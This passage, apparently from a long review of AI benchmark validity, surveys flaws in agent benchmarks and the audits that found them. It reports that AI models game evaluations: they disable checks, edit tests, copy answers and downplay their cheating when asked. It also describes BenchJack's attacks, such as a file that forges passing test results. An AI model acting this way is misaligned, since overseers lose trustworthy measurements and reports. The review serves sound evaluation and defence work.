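| MLE-bench | Enter machine-learning competitions | 90 | 100 | 92.3 | 94.1 | – |
| Cybench | Solve hacking puzzles | 100 | 100 | 69.2 | 89.7 | – |
| GAIA | Research answers to questions | 60 | 100 | 53.8 | 71.3 | – |
| τ-bench | Serve airline and shop customers | 100 | 50 | 46.2 | 65.4 | 40 points too high (airline tasks) |
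| OSWorld | Operate a computer | 80 | 66.7 | 46.2 | 64.3 | 28 points too low (Chrome tasks) |
| SWE-Lancer | Do freelance programming jobs | 80 | 50 | 53.8 | 61.3 | 100% possible without doing any task |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix software bugs | 100 | 50 | 30.8 | 60.3 | – |
| BIRD | Write database queries | 60 | 50 | 46.2 | 52.1 | – |
| WebArena | Use copies of websites | 40 | 50 | 46.2 | 45.4 | 5.2 points too high |
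| KernelBench | Write fast code for graphics chips | 80 | 0 | 53.8 | 44.6 | 31 points too high |

Of the ten benchmarks, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all had gaps in their reporting. These counts include minor flaws, because a benchmark is counted if it misses a single checklist item. MLE-bench counts as flawed in task validity only because its instructions to agents don't state the versions of tools such as Python. The reporting gaps are more uniform. Only MLE-bench reported statistical significance, and only GAIA reported anything like a trivial agent's score, which was the results of a search engine.

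The checklist's points barely reflect how serious a flaw is. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer without doing any of the work, so a high score there is meaningless unless somebody checks how the agent got it. SWE-Lancer lost two of its ten task-validity points for this flaw, yet it still scored one point higher overall than SWE-bench Verified. MLE-bench's perfect outcome score comes from one item, the only one that applied to its kind of grader, and that item accounts for a third of its overall score.

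Yes-or-no marks also leave room for judgement. In the main text of their paper, Zhu and colleagues fault WebArena for using a language model as a grader without validating it. But in the detailed assessment, they give WebArena the point for validation because its developers reported the grader's accuracy in an appendix.

### Measuring the flaws

The experiments are more informative than the points. KernelBench tests each program on random inputs, but it varied only the numbers in them and never their shape or layout in memory. A program that would break on other layouts could therefore pass tests that sound thorough in the paper. To estimate the effect, Zhu and colleagues had a language model look for bugs in a sample of programs and write new tests. They checked the tests by hand and then ran them on all the programs from an earlier project. The share of correct programs was 31 percentage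 points lower than under KernelBench's own tests. All the programs came from one project, so the error could be larger or smaller for another system.

OSWorld, by contrast, scored agents too low. Some of its tasks use live websites, and the grader looks for particular elements in a page's code. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a blog post on the project, describes a site that removed a label from its search form. The grader still looked for the label, so it marked correct actions as wrong. Changes like this had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks, and the best open-source agent's score on those 46 tasks was 28 percentage points too low. Because 13 is 28% of 46, we would expect an error of this size if the agent could have solved every broken task. The effect on the overall OSWorld score would be smaller, because the benchmark has other sections.

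WebArena's errors were smaller, between 1.4 and 5.2 points. Its graders accepted some replies padded with irrelevant material, and its language-model grader made obvious mistakes. In one task, an agent had to work out how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The right answer was 63 minutes. The agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the grader marked it correct.

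SWE-Lancer had a flaw that let agents overwrite its test files, even though the developers had protected them with a password.

### How doing nothing earned 38% on τ-bench

In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer who wants something from an airline or an online shop. The agent talks to the customer and can read and change a database, for instance by cancelling a booking. It must also follow a policy document.

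The grader ignores most of the conversation. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, define the reward for a task as

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the correct actions would produce, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every piece of information on a list of required answers. This method is fast and objective, and agents can word their messages however they like.

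Suppose a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket, read the policy and refuse. A refusal changes nothing, so the correct final database is the same as the initial one. The task also has no required answers, so the second factor is 1 whatever the agent says. An agent that stops immediately, without looking up the ticket or telling the customer anything, leaves the database unchanged and gets r = 1 × 1 = 1.

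Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o, then a leading model, had scored about 35% on the airline tasks. A second trivial agent that output all the data scored 40%, because it also passed a task whose required answer appeared somewhere in the data.

τ-bench's special measure of reliability makes the idle agent look even better. Yao and colleagues wanted to know how often an agent would succeed every time in k attempts at the same task. If it passed c of n runs, their estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. GPT-4o's average on the shop tasks fell from about 61% for one attempt to about 25% for eight. The idle agent passes the same 19 airline tasks on every run, so it scores 38% for any k.

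The case can violate either validity condition, depending on what counts as solving the task. If the task is to leave the database unchanged, an agent with no knowledge of airline rules can solve it, so task validity fails. Outcome validity fails if the task is to recognize the rule and refuse, because the grader marks the idle agent as successful when it has not solved the task. Zhu and colleagues use τ-bench in their introduction to illustrate a failure of task validity, but deduct the points under outcome validity.

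The refusal tasks still test something useful. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports scores on the 50 airline tasks of 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 30% for GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort, and 10% for DeepSeek R1. DeepSeek R1 passed only five tasks, so it failed at least 14 of the 19 that an idle agent passes. Unless its runs crashed, it failed those tasks by making changes it should not have made. An agent that resists a pushy customer deserves credit, but the grader gives the same credit to an agent that never replies.

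Replacing the database grader with a language model that reads the whole conversation could make grading less accurate. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) compared both methods with human judgements on τ²-bench, a later version of the benchmark. Two annotators, one of them Im, labelled 120 conversations, and Im weighted the results to represent 2,160. The database grader wrongly passed about 7% of conversations and wrongly failed about 11%. The language model wrongly passed about 40%. It also passed all 11 conversations in which the annotators agreed that the agent had made a forbidden change, while the database grader failed all 11.

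### What the assessment of τ-bench missed

Zhu and colleagues gave τ-bench full marks for task validity, including the points for a correct answer key and solvable tasks. They explain that they did so because the τ-bench paper, by Yao and colleagues, describes manual checks. But the most extensive check in that paper, more than 40 trial runs per task, covered the shop tasks.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read records of what 13 models did on the 50 airline tasks and found problems in 25 of the tasks. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy. In eight, the customer's instructions were ambiguous, and in another eight, the database or the grading was wrong. Another team had already reported many of the same errors.

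When Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 tasks, the average chance of passing a task five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the removed tasks had averaged only about 1.6%. Some of the rise comes from the team's search method, which started with tasks that almost every agent failed. But the team then checked each task by hand, and an answer key that breaks the airline's own rules is wrong regardless of the pass rate.

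τ-bench therefore gave unearned passes to idle agents and unfair failures to competent ones. Zhu and colleagues caught the first problem by running an agent. They missed the second where they relied on the developers' description, just as a reviewer with a document checklist might. Their experiments tested the flaws they suspected, but a benchmark could earn a point for a good description without a similar test.

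### Revising CVE-Bench

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair one benchmark, *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), which allows a before-and-after comparison. *CVE-Bench* tests whether agents can exploit 40 critical security flaws in real web applications. The best agents exploited up to 13% of them.

In one kind of attack, the agent has to make the web application contact a forbidden server. During trial runs, the developers noticed that an agent based on GPT-4o, not a strong model for this work, kept succeeding at a complicated task of this kind. Agents were contacting the server themselves, and the grader checked only that the server had been contacted. The developers changed the server to accept traffic only from the application. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang report in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that the change affected three tasks and lowered success rates by up to 10%.

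The second repair changed how the benchmark grades attacks that extract data from a database by measuring delays. The grader had looked for a delay command in the database's log, but the command could appear there without running. Agents now have to produce the data itself. This change affected nine tasks and lowered success rates by up to 32.5%. That figure is the source of the statement in the checklist paper's abstract that ABC reduced overestimation by 33%.

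It is unclear what these percentages are shares of. The checklist paper calls the 33% an absolute reduction, but nine tasks out of 40 can lower an overall score by at most 22.5 points, and three tasks by at most 7.5. An agent that scored 13% can't lose 32.5 points either. The figures may refer to a subset of tasks or to different agents. They are also the largest drops ("up to"), so the average could be much lower.

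The specific repairs are convincing, because a command that never runs shouldn't count as an attack. But they are weaker evidence that the checklist helps, since they come from a single benchmark. Yuxuan Zhu, Antony Kellermann and Daniel Kang helped create both the benchmark and the checklist. All three knew the code well and might have found the same faults without a list. Nobody has compared their revision with one by a team that didn't have the checklist.

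### Repairs and replacements

The code repository for UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist* includes patches for OSWorld's broken Chrome tasks and for a flaw in τ-bench that lets agents pass tasks by doing nothing, but the patches only help people who install them. In September 2026, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reported that an agent that did nothing still passed 5 of the 115 shop tasks under τ-bench's official grader.

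Others have replaced the faulty τ-bench tasks or dropped them. Princeton's leaderboard now bases its main results on *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps 26 of the original 50 tasks and excludes those with wrong answer keys, ambiguous instructions or impossible dates. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has released *𝜏³-Bench*, which includes corrections to the older tasks, some of them prompted by outside audits. Its code repository, *tau2 bench*, lists more than 75 fixes. Even with a correct answer key, though, a refusal task will still reward an agent that does nothing if the grader checks only that the database is unchanged.

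CVE-Bench is now at version 2.1.0, which also replaced one of the attack types that count as a success. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), OpenAI was still using version 1.0 in February 2026, when it reported a score of 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Without a run on the revised version, readers can't tell how much of that score depends on grading flaws the developers have since fixed.

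## What does trying to break a benchmark show that reading it does not?

Zhu and colleagues ran experiments on flaws they already suspected. An adversarial audit can start without a suspected flaw, because any way of scoring well without doing the tasks reveals one. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) automated such audits with BenchJack, a program that directs an AI coding agent to attack a benchmark.

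### Eight kinds of flaw

The team reviewed published cases of reward hacking, in which an AI system raises its score without doing the intended task, and sorted the causes into eight classes. They then audited ten benchmarks. For each class, the last column gives the number of benchmarks where it was a main reason the attack worked. Some benchmarks are counted under two classes.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Benchmarks |
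|---|---|---|
| No isolation | The agent and the grader share files or a computer, so the agent can interfere with the grading | 4 |
| Answers within reach | The agent can find the answers in its files or online | 2 |
| Agent's text run as code | The grader executes something the agent wrote | 2 |
| Unprotected AI judge | The agent's reply contains instructions that sway the model doing the grading | 0 |
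| Loose text matching | A reply that lists many possible answers counts as correct | 1 |
| Gaps in the grading logic | The grader skips a check or treats an error as a pass | 1 |
| Trust in the agent's results | The grader relies on test results or logs that the agent could have forged | 4 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers the tasks don't require, such as administrator rights | 0 |

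Flaws can be harmless alone and serious together. Open internet access gives an agent little advantage unless the answers are also online.

Wang and colleagues turned the classes into the Agent-Eval Checklist, a set of 30 yes-or-no questions for developers. Most are about specific protections, such as whether the grading code runs outside the agent's container (a sealed-off software environment) and whether crashed tasks still count in the total. Under the checklist, developers should also run an agent that gives only empty replies and treat any score above zero as a flaw. That test would have exposed the problem with τ-bench's refusal tasks before release. For the last two items, developers should read the grading code as an attacker would and attack the whole evaluation themselves.

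### How BenchJack attacks a benchmark

BenchJack first reads the benchmark's code to map how tasks run, where grading happens and where the agent's output reaches the grader. It then looks for each of the eight flaws and records where it found them, which tasks they affect and how serious they seem. Ordinary code-scanning software helps with simple patterns but misses most logic errors.

In the third stage, BenchJack writes an attack and runs it, then examines the tasks on which it failed, revises it and tries again. Someone who only reads the code might overrate a harmless flaw or dismiss a serious one, but a high score from an agent that did no work proves that the flaw is serious.

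BenchJack's attack must start the benchmark in the official way, without changing it beforehand, and may use only the information and actions available to a model during a real test. It can't simply replace the grader with one that passes everything.

SWE-bench Verified tests whether an agent can fix software bugs. The harness puts the agent's changes into a container and runs the tests there. It first restores the official test files, so an agent gains nothing by editing them, but it leaves other new files in place. BenchJack added a nine-line file that made the testing software report success on every test, and it scored 500 out of 500 without fixing a bug.

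### Results on ten benchmarks

BenchJack reported 219 flaws and produced a working attack on every benchmark. The table gives the share of tasks it passed without solving them, before and after one round of repairs.

| Benchmark | What agents do | Original (%) | After repairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Use copies of websites | 100 | 6 |
| OSWorld | Operate a computer | 100 | 8 |
| AgentBench | Do a mixture of tasks | 33 | 15 |
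| SWE-bench Pro | Fix harder software problems | 100 | 23 |
| NetArena | Manage computer networks | 99 | 69 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix software bugs | 100 | 80 |
| SkillsBench | Apply specialist coding skills | 90 | 90 |
| Terminal-Bench | Work from a command line | 100 | 95 |
| MLE-bench | Enter machine-learning competitions | 99 | 99 |
| FrontierSWE | Complete long software projects | 100 | 100 |

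The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor measure of how easy it is to cheat. Most of the 219 flaws affected either a single task or every task, and one flaw that affects every task is enough for a perfect score. The attacks confirmed only the flaws they used. The only evidence for the others is an AI system's reading of the code, and some may be harmless or wrongly identified.

Two of the benchmarks with near-perfect scores have real weaknesses, but a model might not score as high on them under normal test conditions. On WebArena, the program that stood in for the agent's language model also answered the calls meant for the AI judge, which a real agent could not do. On MLE-bench, BenchJack downloaded the original competition data, although its instructions said that the agent must not download files to cheat.

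### Which repairs held

A second coding agent repaired each benchmark after seeing the attack and the list of flaws. Almost all the original attacks then failed. But when BenchJack looked for new attacks, its success rate fell by more than half on only four benchmarks: WebArena, OSWorld, AgentBench and SWE-bench Pro.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to isolation. Repairs tended to hold if the grader's evidence came from a process or container that the agent didn't control. On SkillsBench, the agent and the grader shared a container. The repair there deleted suspicious files below a certain size, so BenchJack made its files bigger. Similar patches won't help for long, so the developers would have to move the grading to a process or container the agent doesn't control.

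Isolation isn't sufficient, however. The repair to MLE-bench removed the private answers from the agent's container, but an agent with internet access could still work them out from public competition data. The repair to SWE-bench Pro stopped the attack on all 465 tasks from non-Python projects, but BenchJack still passed 171 of the 266 tasks from Python projects.

The team repeated the cycle of attack and repair three times on the four more secure benchmarks. The share of tasks BenchJack could pass fell below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. The paper's abstract gives the starting share as nearly 100%, but AgentBench started at 33%. A share of zero means only that BenchJack, using one coding agent, found no further attack.

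### What the 2025 checklist had missed

Zhu and colleagues had assessed four of these benchmarks in 2025 with their Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Their item scores show which of BenchJack's main findings they had already flagged.

| Benchmark | Already flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | None | The grader trusts test results that the agent can forge |
| MLE-bench | None | Agents can work out the answers from public data, and the grader doesn't count some errors as failures |
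| WebArena | A reply can list many answers, and agents can slip instructions to the AI judge | The agent's browser can open the files that contain the answers |
| OSWorld | None | The grader runs text from the agent's computer as code, trusts files the agent can fake, and rewards giving up on some tasks |

All four benchmarks got the point for keeping agents away from the answers, and all except WebArena got the point for having no vulnerabilities in their implementation. SWE-bench Verified's evaluation process is described as secure in the explanation beside its mark. MLE-bench had the highest overall score of the ten benchmarks in the 2025 assessment, yet BenchJack passed 74 of its 75 competitions, both before and after the repair.

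The checklist did reveal one problem that remained after the first repair to WebArena. BenchJack still passed 52 tasks with a single reply that listed common answers, a weakness for which Zhu and colleagues had already marked the benchmark down.

Part of the explanation is that the 2025 checklist has an item on whether the agent can reach the correct answers, but no separate item on whether it can forge the evidence that the grader reads. A reviewer could find that SWE-bench Verified hides its tests from the agent, award the point and never consider forged results. The same team did notice that agents could overwrite the tests in SWE-Lancer, so careful readers can find such flaws.

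The comparison shows that a point for security means only that the reviewers found no problem. It isn't entirely fair to the earlier team, because Wang and colleagues used that team's findings when they drew up their eight classes and had newer coding agents, and some of the benchmarks' code may have changed in between.

### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified had already been through an unusually thorough human review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the history. The original SWE-bench (2023) built its tasks from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model passes a task if its change makes the failing tests succeed and breaks nothing else the tests cover. But some tests rejected correct fixes, and some bug reports were too vague for anyone to know what the tests required.

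In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers working independently on each. The 500 tasks kept after the review became SWE-bench Verified, and AI companies soon routinely reported scores on it when they released models.

Progress later slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were to blame, OpenAI took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

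- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct fix didn't need. One test required a function with a particular name that the bug report never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three problems at once, and the task described only one of them.
- The other 5.1% had assorted faults.

OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model struggled with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but it still amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. A model that solved all but those 82 would score about 84%, only slightly above the record at the time.

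Some models still passed tasks that should have been almost impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one of these tasks, the tests required a setting that the description didn't call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had recalled the setting from a later version of the software.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given them away, so OpenAI used a second model to check the strongest cases for this. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so from a task's identification number alone.

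In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Three months later, Wang and colleagues published their attack on all 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks. The recommendation could still be sound on contamination, because a model can cheat on a task that was not in its training data.

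### What an attack can't find

BenchJack would not have found most of the faulty tests that OpenAI's audit found. It looks for ways to pass without solving the task, whereas those tests rejected correct solutions. Wang and colleagues do not make this distinction when they cite the audit as evidence that incorrect solutions could pass.

This blind spot matters most for tests of dangerous abilities, where unfair failures make a model look safer than it is. An adversarial audit also doesn't show whether the tasks measure the right thing. The hypothetical refusal benchmark would still omit the tactful attacker even if its grader ran on a separate, secure computer.

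### How often models cheat

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show models using BenchJack's attacks in normal tests, and that some of the attacks might be hard for models to devise. They do cite one model, IQuest-Coder-V1, that copied about a quarter of its correct answers on SWE-bench from the project's recorded history, which included the later fixes. Its developer had reported a score of 81.4%.

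The US standards institute NIST has looked for cheating more systematically. Its AI centre, CAISI, used language models to search the records of its past evaluations, and people checked each successful case. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, count it as cheating when a model exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the task works in practice. They report the share of all runs in which a model succeeded by cheating:

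| Benchmark | How models cheated | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
| Cybench | Found solutions to hacking puzzles online | 0.3% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's private version) | Crashed the server without using the intended security flaw | 4.8% |

These are minimum figures, because the search may have missed some cases. On SWE-bench Verified, BenchJack could pass every task by cheating, while the models CAISI tested did so in about 0.3% of runs. According to CAISI, all five cases of disabled checks or code written to suit the tests came from o4-mini, raising its score by one percentage point. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks.

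Attempts were much more common than successes. CAISI searched 14 models' Cybench runs for guessing. Every model had tried at least once to guess a puzzle's secret answer, and none succeeded. Five models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but this failed because the harness restores the tests. OpenAI's o3 added a file to change how the testing software ran, a cruder version of BenchJack's attack, which also failed. The low rates therefore partly reflect the models' lack of skill at cheating, and models may get better at it.

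CAISI published these findings in late 2025, and the models it studied are now old. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined newer models in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, and found that all of them sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tasks. It found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates count attempts, so they can't be compared with CAISI's figures for successful cheating. AISI reviews the records of its published capability tests by hand and knows of no successful cheating in the results it reports.

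Asking the models about their cheating is not a reliable substitute for such a review. When AISI asked, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often didn't mention it in their written reasoning.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends reading the records of test runs as well as closing loopholes. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. It could find no clear rule on this in the benchmark's documentation, so it learned of the difference from the other evaluators' published records. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline and limits internet access in its hacking tests to software installation and approved sites.

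## Can reviewers tell whether a benchmark measures what it claims?

A benchmark can withstand every attack and still test the wrong thing. BetterBench (Reuel et al.) leaves construct validity to experts in each benchmark's field and describes its checklist as only a minimum standard. It warns that a good score doesn't establish that a benchmark suits a particular use.

### Why validity is harder to check than a licence

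A reviewer can check for a software licence in a minute, and a second reviewer will nearly always agree. To assess construct validity, a reviewer has to judge each step of the argument linking the task to the property the benchmark is meant to measure. If a team claims to measure medical competence with exam questions, a reviewer should ask how much of a doctor's competence the exam covers, and whether a model that passes would cope with a patient who leaves out half the symptoms. The paper may not answer either question, and a reviewer without medical training may not think to ask them.

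Four of BetterBench's design criteria come close to addressing whether a benchmark measures what it claims. Developers should define the tested concept, describe how it translates into the task, describe the intended uses or users, and explain how people should and shouldn't interpret the score. A reviewer can confirm that a paper contains these descriptions without deciding whether they are right. For instance, the paper for the invented benchmark of 500 harmful requests could say that safe models refuse harmful requests, so the test counts refusals. That sentence connects the concept to the task, but it doesn't account for attackers who phrase their requests politely.

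Some properties depend partly on how people use a model. Reuel and colleagues give factual accuracy as an example. A realistic test of it would need to reflect real conversations, but model developers disclose little about them.

### What 29 reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

To examine construct validity, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for benchmarks and language models reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then screened the titles and abstracts and left 522. A team of 29 experts read those papers and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

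The team tested the automatic screening on 50 papers that team members had also sorted by hand. The model kept eight of the nine relevant papers, but nine is too few to show how many relevant papers it missed overall.

One reviewer answered a long list of questions about each paper, covering the phenomenon (the property the benchmark is meant to measure), the task, the metric and the claims. A second reviewer sorted the answers into standard categories, and the first checked the sorting. Bean and colleagues used the results to write eight recommendations, each with a short checklist. The last column of the table gives any related finding from the review.

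| Recommendation | What developers should do | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Give a precise definition, state its scope and measure its components separately | 78.2% gave a definition, but 47.8% of the definitions were of contested concepts |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Control for unrelated skills, such as following a required format | 21.1% required a structured format for at least some answers |
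| Build a representative dataset | Sample from a defined range of possible items and check their quality | 12.3% used only material that was readily available, and 17.1% used any random sampling |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Explain changes and compare results with the original test | 42.6% took at least some items from existing benchmarks |
| Prepare for contamination | Test for leaked items and keep some items private | – |
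| Use statistics to compare models | Justify the number of items and report uncertainty | 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests |
| Analyse errors | Find out whether models fail for reasons unrelated to the phenomenon | – |
| Justify construct validity | Explain the reasoning from definition to task, metric and claim | 53.4% gave some evidence of validity |

The sampling problem can be hard to spot. AIME, a mathematics competition that many developers use to test models, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's results on these problems wouldn't predict how it handles larger numbers. A reviewer who knew only that the questions came from a respected competition would probably miss this.

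The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes papers that merely suggested their design captured what users want. Evidence from realistic use is rarer. The paper reports that 31.2% of the benchmarks included a comparison with a more realistic setting, but its appendix shows that the reviewers already considered most of these benchmarks realistic. Only 23 papers, about 5%, compared their results with those from a more realistic setting.

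Bean and colleagues also apply their recommendations to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its developers said the problems require both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but they didn't measure the two separately. They recognized that arithmetic slips could distort the results and gave their own model a calculator, but didn't include one in the benchmark. Models later did much worse on new questions of the same kind, which suggests that the original questions had leaked into training data. Bean and colleagues still conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but they are more cautious about treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

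The review covers only papers from major conferences, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. This omission may matter particularly for safety tests.

### How often the reviewers agreed

Pairs of reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers. Their average agreement across 30 questions was 0.52, which Bean and colleagues call moderate. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what two people would reach by choosing among the possible answers at random.

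Agreement was much lower on several questions that matter for validity. The two reviewers agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper defined its phenomenon, for an agreement score of 0.07, so the finding that 78.2% of papers gave a definition is weakly supported. Two reviewers who ignored the papers and each answered "yes" at random 78% of the time would have agreed on about 66% of them. Agreement scores were also low on how the developers had sampled the test items (0.12) and how closely the task resembled real use (0.15).

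The reviewers agreed far more often, with a score of 0.93, on whether a task looked like a plausible test of the phenomenon. But agreement can be high because nearly everyone gives the same answer. For example, reviewers judged that 435 papers kept their claims within the scope of their definitions and that only 18 did not. Pairs of reviewers agreed on this question 92.7% of the time, but reviewers who said "yes" at random 96% of the time would have agreed 92.3% of the time. Bean and colleagues used a measure that doesn't adjust for this because the usual alternatives can give misleadingly low scores when one answer dominates. Even so, the 92.7% agreement provides little evidence that reviewers can recognize an exaggerated claim.

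### Reading the test items

Reviewers can also read the test items. The best-known example comes from research on social bias. *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) contains 1,508 pairs of sentences covering nine kinds of bias, including race, religion and disability. The sentences in each pair are supposed to differ only in the words that identify a social group. The benchmark records how often a language model favours the more stereotypical sentence.

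CrowS-Pairs met many of the criteria on a typical quality checklist. Its developers described the format, published the data and scoring code under a clear licence, and presented the work at a peer-reviewed conference. But *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, a 2021 paper by Blodgett and colleagues, found that many sentence pairs in CrowS-Pairs and three similar benchmarks didn't express a clear stereotype or didn't make a meaningful comparison between groups.

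Suppose a bias benchmark pairs "The Somali man missed his train" with "The Swedish man missed his train". The pair has the right format, but neither sentence expresses a familiar stereotype. A model might assign a higher probability to one sentence only because its wording is more common in the training data. The benchmark would still count that difference as evidence for or against bias, so a thousand such pairs would produce a precise score with no clear meaning.

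The CrowS-Pairs developers have added a warning to their code repository that, because of the problems Blodgett and colleagues found, the dataset "may not be a good indicator" of social bias in language models. But the data are still available, and someone who reads only the original paper won't see the warning.

*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) found that StereoSet, another of the four benchmarks, covers some social categories much more heavily than others. A model that improves on the heavily covered categories can therefore look fairer overall while remaining biased about religion or gender. The survey also notes that people may disagree about whether a statement such as "Asians are good at math" is negative, neutral or positive.

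Reviewers can save time by reading a random sample of a benchmark's items. If 10% of the items are faulty, a sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one faulty item. If only 1% are faulty, the chance falls to about 39%. The reviewer must also be able to recognize the fault, and a sample can't include questions that the developers forgot to write. To notice that none of the 500 harmful requests mentions nerve agents, a chemist would have to read them all and compare them with a list of known dangers.

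### MedCheck, a checklist for medical benchmarks

A checklist for a single field can build some expert knowledge into its questions. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu et al., 2025) introduced MedCheck, a checklist of 46 criteria for medical benchmarks. Reviewers check, for example, whether medical experts took part in the work and whether the benchmark tests a model's ability to admit uncertainty. Each criterion earns 0 points if the developers ignored it, 1 if they addressed it partly or only mentioned it, and 2 if they met it fully.

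The team applied the checklist to 56 benchmarks. A version of GPT-4o first read the documents and proposed scores. Three language-processing researchers with experience in clinical computing then divided up the benchmarks, checked the evidence and set the final scores, discussing difficult cases as a group. The table shows the average share of available points for each stage.

| Stage | Criteria | Average score (%) | Example of a criterion |
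|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 12 | 74.5 | The metrics are closely related to clinical tasks |
| Data | 11 | 74.7 | Experts reviewed the data |
| Evaluation method | 8 | 52.1 | The test includes variations in the input |
| Validity | 6 | 49.1 | Scores correlate with clinical performance |
| Documentation and governance | 9 | 66.2 | Somebody is responsible for long-term maintenance |

Validity had the lowest average score. Only one of the 56 benchmarks came with data on whether its scores matched performance in clinical use. About half of the others came with only a theoretical discussion of the connection, which earned one of the two points, and the rest came with neither.

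This criterion shows how a specialized checklist can make validity easier to review. The reviewer asks whether anyone has compared exam scores with clinical results, rather than whether the exam measures clinical skill. That question has a factual answer, and a hospital choosing a model would find it useful to know that no one has made the comparison. But even a small or badly designed study could earn full marks.

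Other criteria, such as whether a task realistically represents clinical work, still require medical judgement. Chen and colleagues call their three reviewers domain experts, but describe them as language-processing researchers rather than practising doctors. The reviewers' agreement was high (0.78) on five benchmarks that all three scored, but people with similar training could overlook the same clinical problem.

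Some of the published percentages conflict. According to the main text, 88% of the benchmarks fail to address contamination. According to the appendix, 45% don't mention it and another 48% look for it but don't deal with what they find, which adds up to 93%. The main text and appendix give nearly the same figure for benchmarks that don't test whether models cope with altered or noisy input, almost nine in ten.

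Chen and colleagues also tried to validate MedCheck. They took three benchmarks, one each with a high, middling and low MedCheck score, and compared three models' results on each with the same models' results on 100 published clinical cases. The correlation was 0.995 for the benchmark with the highest score and 0.932 for the one with the lowest. This is encouraging, but with only three models and three benchmarks, the difference could easily be due to chance.

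A second comparison, with a test of medical safety, is weaker. Models that did better on PubMedQA, a benchmark with a low MedCheck score, tended to do worse on safety. This pattern depends on OpenAI's o3 scoring 16% on PubMedQA, compared with 80% for the much older GPT-3.5. Guessing among PubMedQA's three answers would earn about 33%, so the 16% probably reflects a fault in the test run. The team describes this analysis as exploratory and calls for independent validation.

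### From refusals to reduced harm

A reviewer can't use a similar checklist of evidence to settle whether the invented refusal benchmark measures safety, but can at least write out the argument that it does. The table sets out that argument, starting with the count of refusals and ending with less harm in the world.

| Step in the argument | Can a reviewer verify it from the paper? |
|---|---|
| The model refused 480 of the 500 requests | Yes, if the team published the replies or a detailed record |
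| The refusals gave the user no useful help | Partly, if the team reports how it checked the grader |
| The requests resemble those that dangerous users would make | Partly, because the paper can explain the choice but an expert has to judge it |
| Users who reword a request or split it into innocent-looking steps also fail | Only if the team tested this |
| Those users can't easily get the same help elsewhere | No, because this depends on other models and public information |
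| Fewer or less serious harmful acts follow | No, because this requires evidence from outside the benchmark |

Most papers on such tests would support the top of the table much better than the bottom. Small doubts about each step also add up to a large doubt about the whole argument. If a reader accepted the count and gave each of the five later steps an 80% chance of being right, assuming the earlier steps were right, the whole argument would have a 33% chance of being right.

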